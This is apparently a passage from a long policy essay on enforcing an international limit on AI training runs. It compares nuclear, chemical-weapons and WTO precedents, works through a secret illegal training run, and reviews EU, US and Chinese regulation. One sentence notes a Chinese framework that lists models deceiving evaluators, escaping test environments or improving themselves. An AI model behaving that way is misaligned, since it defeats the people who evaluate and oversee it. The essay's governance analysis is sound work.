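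The arrangement works well when the facts are clear. The stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later. Nobody needed a formal finding, partly because North Korea had announced the test itself.

Shared data can also clear a country that is wrongly suspected of a violation. In August 1997 American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon near its Arctic test site on Novaya Zemlya. Seismologists used data from several countries to show that the event had occurred under the Kara Sea, about 130 km from the site, and the US government eventually accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion. If the United States had been the only country with the data, Russia would have found it much harder to show that it had not tested a weapon.

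Scher and colleagues borrow part of this approach. Their technical body would pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the United States and China, and each country would run its own verification effort. This suits two rivals that would never trust a neutral judge, but it suits other countries less well because they would have to choose between an American and a Chinese interpretation.

The approach also depends on evidence that can be collected from outside the country. Seismometers can detect an underground nuclear explosion from thousands of kilometres away, but outsiders cannot easily tell a training run from ordinary use of the chips. A test-ban organisation for AI would need instruments inside the data centres, so it would face problems of access that its nuclear counterpart largely avoids.

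### Syria and the chemical weapons organisation

The OPCW began with a similar division of labour. From 2014, its mission investigating chemical attacks in the Syrian civil war could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A separate investigation, run jointly with the UN, could name the attacker, and it blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the joint investigation's mandate in 2017.

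The OPCW's members got around the veto in June 2018 by voting 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. In April 2020 its new team reported reasonable grounds to believe that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in March 2017. The OPCW's executive council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the places where it had made them. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the members suspended its right to vote and hold office in the organisation.

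Syria was the first member whose voting rights the OPCW suspended. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty largely symbolic, though it signalled that other members would not accept breaches. Russia blocked stronger measures in the Security Council (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*).

On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights. *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), a report for the Syrian state news agency, says the decision was by consensus. A rebel offensive had overthrown President Bashar al-Assad in 2024, and the suspension had contributed little if anything to his fall. The new government let inspectors into undeclared sites, where they found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. According to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates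 Syria’s voting rights* (2026), Assad's government had declared 26 sites in 2013, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more.

The ruling therefore neither disarmed Assad nor revealed his hidden weapons, but it did give the next government a reason to cooperate, since doing so could restore Syria's voting rights. OPCW inspectors now have a permanent presence in Syria and can interview witnesses to the attacks, as The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) reports. Even late cooperation helps with chemical weapons, because stockpiles last for decades and evidence stays useful. An AI treaty could not wait for a change of government, because the illegal model would be running in the meantime.

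Powerful states are also harder to judge. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Wasil noted that November that the OPCW had opened no official investigation into the alleged use. Russia had by then lost its seat on the OPCW's executive council because members did not re-elect it, a decision that required no finding about chemical weapons.

### Trade rulings and retaliation

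The World Trade Organization (WTO) is the closest example of a working body limited to rules and rulings. If one member complains that another's tariffs or subsidies break the rules, a panel of three experts usually hears the case. The WTO adopts the panel's report unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, so the loser cannot veto it. If the loser does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually with tariffs on the loser's goods. The retaliation must be equivalent to the harm to the winner, and an arbitrator settles disputes about the amount.

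This means a country that ignores a ruling can lose money, even though the WTO has no power to coerce it. In October 2019 the WTO authorised the United States to impose tariffs on up to $7.5 billion of European goods a year because of subsidies to Airbus. A year later it authorised the European Union to do the same to $4 billion of American goods because of subsidies to Boeing. The two sides agreed a truce in 2021. The American complaint dated from 2004, however, and a 15-year process would be too slow for most violations of a training limit.

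How well retaliation works also depends on the size of the country that won the case. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and the WTO allowed it to retaliate by up to $21 million a year. Tariffs on American goods would mostly have hurt Antigua's own consumers, so the WTO let it suspend American copyrights and other intellectual property rights instead, but the United States kept its restrictions.

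An AI treaty could not copy the principle of equivalence directly. The winner of a trade dispute withdraws concessions as valuable as those it lost. The closest parallel under a training limit would be permission to train an equally large model, which would create a second dangerous model. Retaliation would have to take another form, such as tariffs or a ban on exporting chips. WTO remedies also usually don't cover past harm, so a country that removes an illegal tariff owes nothing for the years it collected it. If a training limit worked the same way, a company could complete an illegal training run, promise not to start another and keep the model.

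The WTO has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. Its Appellate Body needs three members to decide a case, and the United States has blocked new appointments under presidents of both parties, complaining that the body had exceeded its powers. A country that loses before a panel can now appeal to a body with no members, and the ruling has no legal effect while the appeal is pending. Indonesia did this in December 2022, after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports. The EU, China and several other WTO members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals among themselves, but the United States has not joined.

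If a treaty suspends rulings during an appeal and lets any major power block the appointment of appeals judges, that power can keep appealed rulings from ever taking effect without leaving the treaty. An AI treaty could avoid this by letting a ruling stand whenever the appeals body has too few members to hear the case.

### How MIRI's drafts handle a dispute

Article XI of the annotated treaty lets any government raise a concern about another's compliance. The accused government must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the executive council, which can ask the technical staff for more evidence or order a challenge inspection. If the council finds a violation, it can require extra monitoring, restrict the country's AI activities,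 make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend the "protective actions" that Article XII permits.

The short deadlines are meant to encourage governments to wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But Article XI sets deadlines for the accused government's reply and none for the council's final decision. It also specifies no standard of proof, so a majority could rule against a country on the balance of probabilities or on mere suspicion. The accused government may vote if it has a seat on the council.

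Challenge inspections are faster because the inspected country must grant access within 24 hours of the council's order. Officials may meanwhile watch the site and search vehicles that leave it. The country must also approve the members of the inspection team, which could cause further delay unless it has already approved a list of inspectors. Each country faces at most 20 challenge inspections a year unless the council changes the limit.

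In the annotated treaty, a majority of the council can order an inspection. Scher and colleagues propose a two-member council that requires consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own suspected site. Consensus between two rivals can settle misunderstandings, but not a dispute in which one of them has decided to cheat. A similar commission handled disputes under the American–Soviet START treaty of 1991, also by consensus, and Wasil, Barnett and colleagues report in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) that it resolved the disputes that arose. Its successor under the 2010 New START treaty was less successful. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022, the United States formally accused it of non-compliance the following January, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty a month later.

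Both of MIRI's drafts avoid much of this trouble for declared data centres. If the technical staff cannot establish that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off until the staff can. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, so nobody has to prove a violation first, and a mistaken shutdown loses only computing time. The rule is probably the most useful provision in either draft for enforcing a limit quickly, but it does not help with undeclared data centres.

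### Protective actions and their critics

Article XII applies when there is "credible evidence" that a government or company, inside or outside the member countries, is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. Both drafts presume that any unauthorised run above the threshold has this aim. A member government may then take whatever action is necessary and proportionate to stop the work, including cyber-sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. Except in emergencies, the government should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council.

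The government that acts must publish its reasons, name its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. It may not occupy territory permanently or use the action to change the other country's regime. Other members agree not to treat a measured action as a provocation and not to retaliate against it. The council reviews the action and can penalise the government if the action was excessive.

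Formally, this respects separation by function, because the council makes rulings and recommendations and only states use force. But Article XII does not require a ruling before a state uses force, so each government can judge the evidence for itself and answer to the council later. A government that wanted to weaken a rival could call the rival's largest data centres a threat to humanity, destroy them and explain afterwards. If the council's review also required consensus in Scher and colleagues' version, the United States and China could each block criticism of their own strikes.

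The legal basis is doubtful too. The drafts rely on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Some governments read it as covering an imminent attack, but a training run is far from either. The Charter prevails over other treaties, and an agreement between two governments cannot remove a third country's protection against attack. A nuclear-armed government would probably regard the bombing of its data centres as a provocation, even if it had signed a clause saying otherwise.

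MIRI's drafters reply that governments will use force against a threat to their survival whatever a treaty allows, so it is better for the treaty to state when they may do so and add safeguards than to leave the threat of force implicit. They also consider that threat essential, because a reckless government might see superintelligence as a prize and milder measures might not deter it. They insist that force is a last resort and should stop once the danger has passed.

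The first part of this reply is persuasive, since written limits on force could restrain a government that would otherwise have had none. But a written permission may also make force more likely. The precedents the drafters cite are discouraging. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before the American and British bombing in 1998 and did not return for almost four years. The Israeli and American strikes on Iran in 2025 led to the withdrawal of the IAEA's inspectors. A third precedent, the Stuxnet computer worm, damaged Iranian centrifuges without ending inspections, but it only delayed the enrichment programme.

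The threat of force could also discourage honest declarations. The drafters note that concentrating chips at known sites makes them easier to destroy, as happened with Iran's declared enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. This is an advantage for the other members, but it may give a government a reason not to declare its data centres.

Less violent measures might achieve much of the same deterrence. Proposals include switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's data centres, chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licences, and placing important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. Any of these would make a ruling far easier to enforce. They would also give each government a way to damage the other's economy in an unrelated quarrel, so negotiators would have to make sure neither could use the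 switches without the council's approval.

### An illegal run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A company in country A secretly buys 4,000 H100 chips, installs them in two linked, undeclared data centres, and starts training a model with 100 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The run will take 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilisation, it will last 22 days and pass the limit on the eighth day. On day 10, country B's intelligence service notices the heat from the buildings and connects it to a suspicious purchase of chips, and country B complains the same day.

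If country A's government is honest and its regulator has the necessary powers, the design of the international body hardly matters. Police could enter on day 11 and switch off the chips. By then the run would have used up to 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, leaving a half-trained but still illegal model to deal with.

The table shows what could happen if the government delays or protects the company. It uses the deadlines in MIRI's annotated treaty where they apply, and optimistically allows 30 days for a ruling without inspections.

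| | Body limited to rules and rulings | Body that inspects | Body that licenses runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of the run | Country B, which tells the body on day 10 | The same, unless chip records reveal the purchase earlier | The same, unless the chip seller asks for a licence |
| First independent look | None without country A's consent | Day 12 | Day 12 |
| What it must prove | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | A run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Large-scale training without a licence |
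| Earliest ruling | Day 45, after country A's reply on day 15 | Day 15, after two days of checks and a day for the council | Day 12, if inspectors can order a shutdown |
| Compute used by then | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP; the run ended on day 22 | About 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Who can stop the run | Country A | Country A | Country A, or the body if it controls locks on the chips |
| Finished or partial model | Country A decides | Country A decides, unless the treaty bans its use | The body refuses a licence to use it, if its powers extend that far |

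The body limited to rules and rulings would have little evidence besides country B's satellite images and country A's denial. It could still find country A in breach for refusing to answer, much as the IAEA can report a country whose declarations it cannot verify. Attributing the violation to country A would be fairly simple from day 10, because the complaint told country A about the run and it would be responsible for any failure to act. But the ruling would come more than three weeks after the company had finished the run.

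Inspections make the most difference to the evidence. Inspectors could count the chips, read the logs and compare the saved copies of the model. Requesting a challenge inspection immediately, without waiting for country A's explanation, would save five days, and the annotated treaty seems to allow this. If country A refused the inspectors entry, the refusal would itself be a violation, and other governments could see it without understanding AI.

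Licensing would make a violation easier to prove because inspectors would not need to calculate the size of the training run. Large-scale training without a licence would be illegal from the first hour, as an unauthorised uranium mine would have been under the 1946 plans. The advantage over inspections is limited because a company that hides its data centres will not apply for a licence. Licensing would work much better against a company that operates openly and wants to keep its other licences.

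In every column, country A's police have to enter the building unless the chips can be locked remotely. Without remote locks, a ruling can only change country A's incentives. Other governments could cut off its chip imports, but it already has the 4,000 chips. Sanctions would take months to hurt, and a military strike on day 15 would be an act of war over a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

With more chips, even the fastest procedure would be too slow. If the company had 10,000, it would finish in less than nine days, before country B noticed anything, so all three bodies would be dealing with a finished model.

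### What happens to the finished model

The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. They fit on a portable drive, and a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send them abroad in less than three minutes. Searching vehicles for 24 hours before an inspection would not stop this.

OPCW inspectors can watch Syria destroy its chemical munitions at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus. Inspectors could also watch the company delete its weights, but they could not be sure it had no other copy. Ordering deletion still has some national precedent. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition algorithms it had developed with its users' photographs without proper consent. A company that disobeys such an order risks prosecution and can never openly sell the model. That is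 a considerable deterrent to a commercial developer but a weaker one to an intelligence service.

Deletion can also come too soon. The weights and saved copies are the best evidence of how large the run was, and testers would want to know whether the model was dangerous before deciding how urgently to search for other copies. It would be sensible to make the company hand over a sealed copy before deleting the rest, though whoever held it would then possess the illegal model.

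A ban on using the model is easier to enforce than deletion, because customers have to be able to find the model. But such a ban is a decision about deployment. Suppose the company releases the model on day 25 and hospitals in country A start using it to summarise patients' records. If the international body may rule only on training, it can declare that the company broke the limit, but the hospitals can lawfully keep using the model. The company would keep its profits, and other developers would learn that an illegal training run is profitable. If the body can decide case by case which uses may continue, it becomes a regulator of medical software.

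The treaty could avoid that choice with an automatic rule. Once the international body found that a training run was illegal, every member would have to ban everyone except approved testers from selling, copying or running the resulting model. The body would rule only on the training run and would never weigh the model's benefits to hospitals. National authorities would enforce the ban and decide how long hospitals had to switch to another system. The rule would also have to cover any smaller models distilled from the illegal one.

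I think a training limit needs this narrow extension into deployment, but it would still fail if country A's government took the model for itself. In 1980 the International Court of Justice held that Iran was not directly responsible when militants first seized the American embassy in Tehran, but became responsible for their acts once its leaders endorsed the occupation. By the same reasoning, a government that knowingly used the illegal model in its own ministries or armed forces would become responsible for the company's violation. Country A would still have the model, although other governments would then have a much stronger case against it.

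## What national regulators must do for an international limit to work

In the example of the secret training run, country A's police could enter the data centre on day 11 only if national law allowed it. Treaties rarely grant that power directly. The annotated treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* obliges each member to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden AI development within its jurisdiction, and each legislature would have to decide how to do so.

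### How the chemical weapons ban reaches a company

The Chemical Weapons Convention has set governments a similar task since 1997. Each member must write the treaty's bans into its criminal law, for everyone on its territory and for its citizens abroad. It must also appoint a national authority to deal with the OPCW, the body that implements the treaty. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, while the Commerce Department deals with chemical companies.

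In October 1998, Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which turned the treaty into duties for American companies. Phosgene, for example, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. An American plant that makes more than 30 tonnes of it a year must tell the Commerce Department how much it produced last year and expects to produce next year. The US government sends these declarations to the OPCW, which can carry out routine inspections of larger producers with five days' notice. American officials escort the inspectors. If the owner refuses entry, the government can ask a court for a warrant.

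A training limit would need the same steps, but faster ones and heavier penalties.

| Step | Chemical weapons in the United States | A limit on AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Making or using a chemical weapon is a federal crime | Training above the limit is an offence, including for citizens and subsidiaries abroad |
| Reporting duty | Plants declare past and planned production | Developers declare planned runs; data centres declare chips |
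| Inspection access | Consent or a warrant, with five days' notice at some plants | Entry within hours, since a large data centre can pass the limit in days |
| Order to stop | The government asks a court for an injunction | The regulator has the chips switched off, and a court reviews the order afterwards |
| Penalty | Up to $25,000 for each day of refusing an inspection, as first enacted; long prison terms for making weapons | Fines larger than the model's value, loss of chips, and prison for deliberate violations |

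A national law can also weaken the treaty it implements. The 1998 act lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, although the convention has no such exception. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The United States implemented the treaty late as well, and its companies did not file their first declarations until 2000, about three years after the deadline. If a training limit had to wait three years for Congress, better algorithms could make it far too high before any American company had to obey it.

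The statute would also have to give the international body's rulings force in domestic law. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind American courts without legislation. Texas then executed José Medellín, one of the Mexican prisoners whose cases the ICJ had told the United States to review. An American developer could likewise ignore a ruling on its training run unless Congress had made such rulings enforceable.

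An AI statute would also need to state exactly which computers and which kinds of training it covers, especially if a falling threshold eventually brought small machines under the limit. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court overturned a woman's conviction under the 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention because Congress had not clearly said that the act covered local crimes like hers. She had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car and letterbox.

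### The EU's division of powers

The EU's AI Act is the closest working test of regulating frontier models separately from ordinary products. It binds companies directly, without national statutes. The amended text (Osborne Clarke, 2026) applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these models, and member-state authorities supervise most products built with them.

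The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their compute in advance, so the duty can arise during training. This duty is probably the closest rule in force to an international duty to declare training runs, although the developer may continue the run. Ansari points out that the EU relies on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check.

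Developers of these models must also assess and reduce their risks. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the risks include nuclear and biological incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The Commission therefore deals with both potential catastrophes and some matters that OpenAI's 2023 proposal would have left to individual countries.

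### Article 75 and the 2026 Omnibus

OpenAI, Google and other leading developers also sell products built on their own models. Article 75 of the AI Act originally gave the AI Office power to supervise such products, but not exclusively. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the article in July 2026. The AI Office now has sole authority over these products, including those built by another company in the same group, and over AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. A summary from the Council of the EU describes this part of the proposal as centralising oversight.

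Suppose OpenAI sells a tool in France that sorts job applications. The AI Office supervises both the tool and the model it runs on. If a French software company builds a similar tool on the same model, the AI Office supervises only the model, and a French authority supervises the tool. A French authority also supervises the employers who use either product. National authorities supervise some products, including AI in medical devices, critical infrastructure and the courts, even if the model's developer built them.

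The division of authority over the products in Article 75 now depends largely on who built them. This suggests that separation by subject is inconvenient even within one legal system. If a hiring tool discriminates against women, the cause may be the model's training or the software around it, and an authority with access to both can find the cause more easily.

The AI Office still needs national authorities to enforce its inspections. Its officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and seal rooms, but if the company obstructs them, the member state must help, with police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's approval, the judge can check whether the use of force is arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the inspection is needed. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the decision to inspect is lawful. The AI Office can also impose a daily penalty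 of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover. A company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion could owe €5 million for each day it kept inspectors out.

These inspection powers apply to AI products. According to Mondaq, the Commission can demand documents about AI models and, if these are insufficient, carry out its own evaluation.

A national authority that suspects a violation involving a product the AI Office oversees can ask the office to act. The office then has up to four months to say whether it will. That delay is tolerable for a hiring tool, but the illegal training run in the earlier example lasted only 22 days.

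### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over models took effect on 2 August 2026, while the EU was expanding the AI Office (Fortune, 2026). The office sent its first requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), or on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set of requests covered safety, security and outside evaluation. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

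On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacking incidents (Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). It had considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient, but by mid-October it had found no violation and imposed no penalty (Hardwareluxx, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*).

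Lawyers disagree about how far the act's exemption for pre-release research and testing covers models that no one outside the developer can use. Zhang Ying (2026), in *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野*, sees the exemption as a structural gap. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the act may still cover models kept in-house. The act's recitals give this view some support, because they exempt a developer's purely internal use only if it is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. A company that relies on an unreleased model to build its commercial products might not qualify for this exemption.

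On either reading, the Commission has no express power to stop a training run, but it can threaten to keep the finished model off the market. Commissioner Virkkunen made a similar point when she said that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not sell it (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The Commission could not send officials to switch off a data centre in Texas. Member-state authorities have no express power over the size of a training run either.

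The national side of the EU system has hardly been tested. The European Parliament and Council acknowledged that member states had been slow to set up their authorities, and postponed the main duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

### What would carry over to a world body

A world body would lack most of the legal support that the AI Office has. National courts in the EU must apply EU law even where it conflicts with national law, and the Court of Justice can fine a member state that refuses to comply with its judgments. For a world body to have comparable support, every country would have to pass its own statute, which its legislature could later repeal.

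The EU also regulates mainly American companies. But in November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying AI products and proposed codes of conduct instead, partly to help European developers such as France's Mistral. The United States and China would face this conflict between strict rules and domestic companies' interests from the start, since a training limit would bind their own leading companies.

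The EU's procedures for dividing work would be easier to copy. A developer reports a serious incident involving a high-risk product to the AI Office, which forwards the report to the national authority. The office must also warn that authority before removing a product from that country's market. Governments could write both procedures into a treaty, and neither needs a supranational court.

### The United States

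American rules on frontier AI come mainly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Zhang notes that the count includes later retraining, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving compute into post-training. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state. Zhang also says that an Illinois measure lists development itself as a trigger for regulation, but the core disclosure duties still begin with deployment. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

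None of these laws gives a state official clear power to halt a training run because of its size. The penalties are also small compared with the cost of training. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, while a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour. As a stronger sanction, Belfield suggests that a national regulator let companies accumulate large numbers of chips only if they follow the rules.

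President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. If it did so without creating a federal regulator, the United States would have fewer officials able to implement a training limit. A treaty could give Congress an opportunity to settle the dispute by passing a federal law on frontier training that leaves the states' rules on products in place.

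The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press. Because the accord has no legal force, an auditor who discovered an oversized training run could warn the company, but nobody could use the accord to stop the run.

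The president might try to use emergency powers, and the company would probably challenge him in court. In 2023 the Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to require reports on large training runs, but forbidding those runs would require a much broader power. Export controls have more immediate effects, as Anthropic's customers saw in June. They could disrupt training if they kept foreign staff away from a model, but they would be a clumsy substitute for a law that limits training compute.

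### China

China has binding rules that cover AI training, but they apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public in mainland China. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that some of these companies must pass security assessments before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. A developer that used a model only for its own research could therefore avoid many of these duties. Publishing a model's weights may not clearly count as offering a service to the public either.

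Chinese officials are aware of the wider risks. A framework from a national standards committee lists the risks of models that deceive evaluators, escape test environments or improve themselves, and it recommends that developers check safety during training. But the framework is only guidance, and Zhao says it gives outside evaluators no legal right to continuing access.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, could stop a public AI service under these rules. The rules don't limit the size of training runs, but the Chinese government could probably halt a run at any Chinese company within days. In November 2020, regulators stopped a share sale by the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in the world.

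The government could use informal power of this kind to enforce a training limit quickly, but other countries could not easily check whether it had. They could at least learn from a published statute what Chinese companies had to do and which authority was responsible. International inspectors would still have to confirm that the chips were off.

### One company, two authorities

An international inspectorate and a national regulator would often want the same records from the same few companies, and time with the same engineers. They would also compete for staff. Euronews reports that the EU already competes with private companies for AI specialists and plans to draw on a panel of scientists and specialised safety firms. The inspectorate would recruit from the same small group of people, many of whom have worked for the developers or might want to.

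Regulators' responsibilities can overlap even within one legal system. The EU's ban on AI services that "undress" people took effect on 2 December 2026, and national authorities and the AI Office share its enforcement. The same day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to question Google, Apple and Meta about such apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A single app could therefore involve national authorities, the AI Office and the Commission officials who enforce the platform law.

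Sharing evidence would reduce the duplication, but companies have reasons to resist. The Omnibus lets officials use evidence from its investigations of AI products only to enforce the AI Act. Such limits can make companies more open, since a developer may show inspectors its training data more readily if copyright authorities cannot use it. They can also hide violations, because an official who found an illegal training run while investigating advertising might be unable to report it. An AI treaty could require each country to make a single exception for reporting illegal training runs.

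Two authorities may also issue conflicting orders. In May 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this conflicted with its privacy commitments. Under a training limit, inspectors might want to keep an illegal model's weights as evidence while a data protection authority wants the company to delete them. The implementing law should establish in advance that preserving the inspectors' sealed copy takes priority over deletion.

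Export controls could conflict with treaty inspections. Under American rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export, even inside the United States. Foreign inspectors might therefore need a licence to examine a model that the treaty entitles them to inspect, unless Congress has exempted them.

### When a government wants its own companies to win

A regulator may have all the powers it needs and still be reluctant to use them. In 1974 Congress abolished the US Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave regulation to a separate agency. A similar separation would help if an AI regulator sat inside an industry ministry. It would help less if the US president or China's Communist Party leadership wanted their country's developers to stay ahead, since either could pressure a separate agency too.

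Outside authorities can compensate for a weak home regulator. Germany's vehicle authority approved Volkswagen diesel cars whose software reduced emissions only during official tests. American regulators exposed the deception in 2015, after researchers had measured the cars' emissions on the road. The EU then changed its rules. Since 2020, the Commission and other member states have been able to check cars that one national authority has approved, and the Commission can fine the manufacturer up to €30,000 per car. But anyone can buy a car and test it, whereas foreign regulators can examine a training run only if its developer or the home government lets them in.

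Other regulators can also overrule a lenient one if the law allows it. Ireland's data protection authority supervises Meta for the whole EU because Meta has its European headquarters there. The authority planned to order Meta to stop sending users' data to the United States, but not to fine it for past transfers. Authorities in other member states objected, and the EU's data protection board instructed Ireland to impose a fine. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in May 2023. A training treaty could include a similar procedure, but the United States and China would have to accept in advance that foreign regulators could outvote their own.

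Governments can also protect their companies from foreign regulators. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that the Trump administration might treat enforcement of the AI Act as an attack on American commercial interests. An international body would probably meet the same response whenever it ruled against a leading American developer.

### Shared inspections and embedded evaluators

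Joint inspections would avoid much of the duplication. The two authorities could visit a data centre together, copy the same records and write separate reports. The EU already lets national officials inspect on the AI Office's behalf and join its teams. Euratom and IAEA inspectors also share work at nuclear plants. The international body would have to choose the sites and samples itself, because otherwise a national regulator that wanted to protect a company could steer inspectors towards harmless ones.

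In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed more continuous access in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Zhao told The Indian Express that under the plan an independent evaluator would work inside each developer with the same access as an employee, including to the systems that train new models. Agreed checkpoints would apply once a model showed specified dangerous capabilities. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the essay's call to slow development. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

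An evaluator could notice problems that an occasional inspector would miss, such as OpenAI's warning signs in the months before the July attack. An evaluator with access to chip records could also check a run's compute use daily. But Amodei's checkpoints depend on capabilities, so they could stop a run well below a compute limit or allow one above it. An evaluator inside the company's offices might also never learn of a data centre that the company's managers had hidden.

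Evaluators' independence depends largely on who employs them. An AI company that chose and paid its own evaluator could replace one who caused trouble. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and it moves them after at most seven years so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Public employment would not entirely remove the risk that evaluators defer to the company. In 2009 an internal review at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks they oversaw.

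China has another reason for caution. Zhao notes that Amodei's essay combines the slowdown with measures to preserve the American lead, including a block on chip sales to China and restrictions on distillation. The Chinese government will probably judge the proposal by its effect on competition as well as safety. To make evaluators part of an agreement, negotiators would have to place them at the leading developers in both countries and settle the chip dispute separately.

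The national regulator could employ the evaluators and pay them from a levy on all frontier developers. The implementing law could let the evaluators order a short halt to a training run. It could also require them to report a suspected violation to the regulator and the international body at the same time, so that the government could not decide alone whether the international body heard about it. Governments would probably resist this reporting duty more than any other part of the scheme, because a mistaken report could reveal a company's secrets to a rival and accuse the country of a breach it had not committed.
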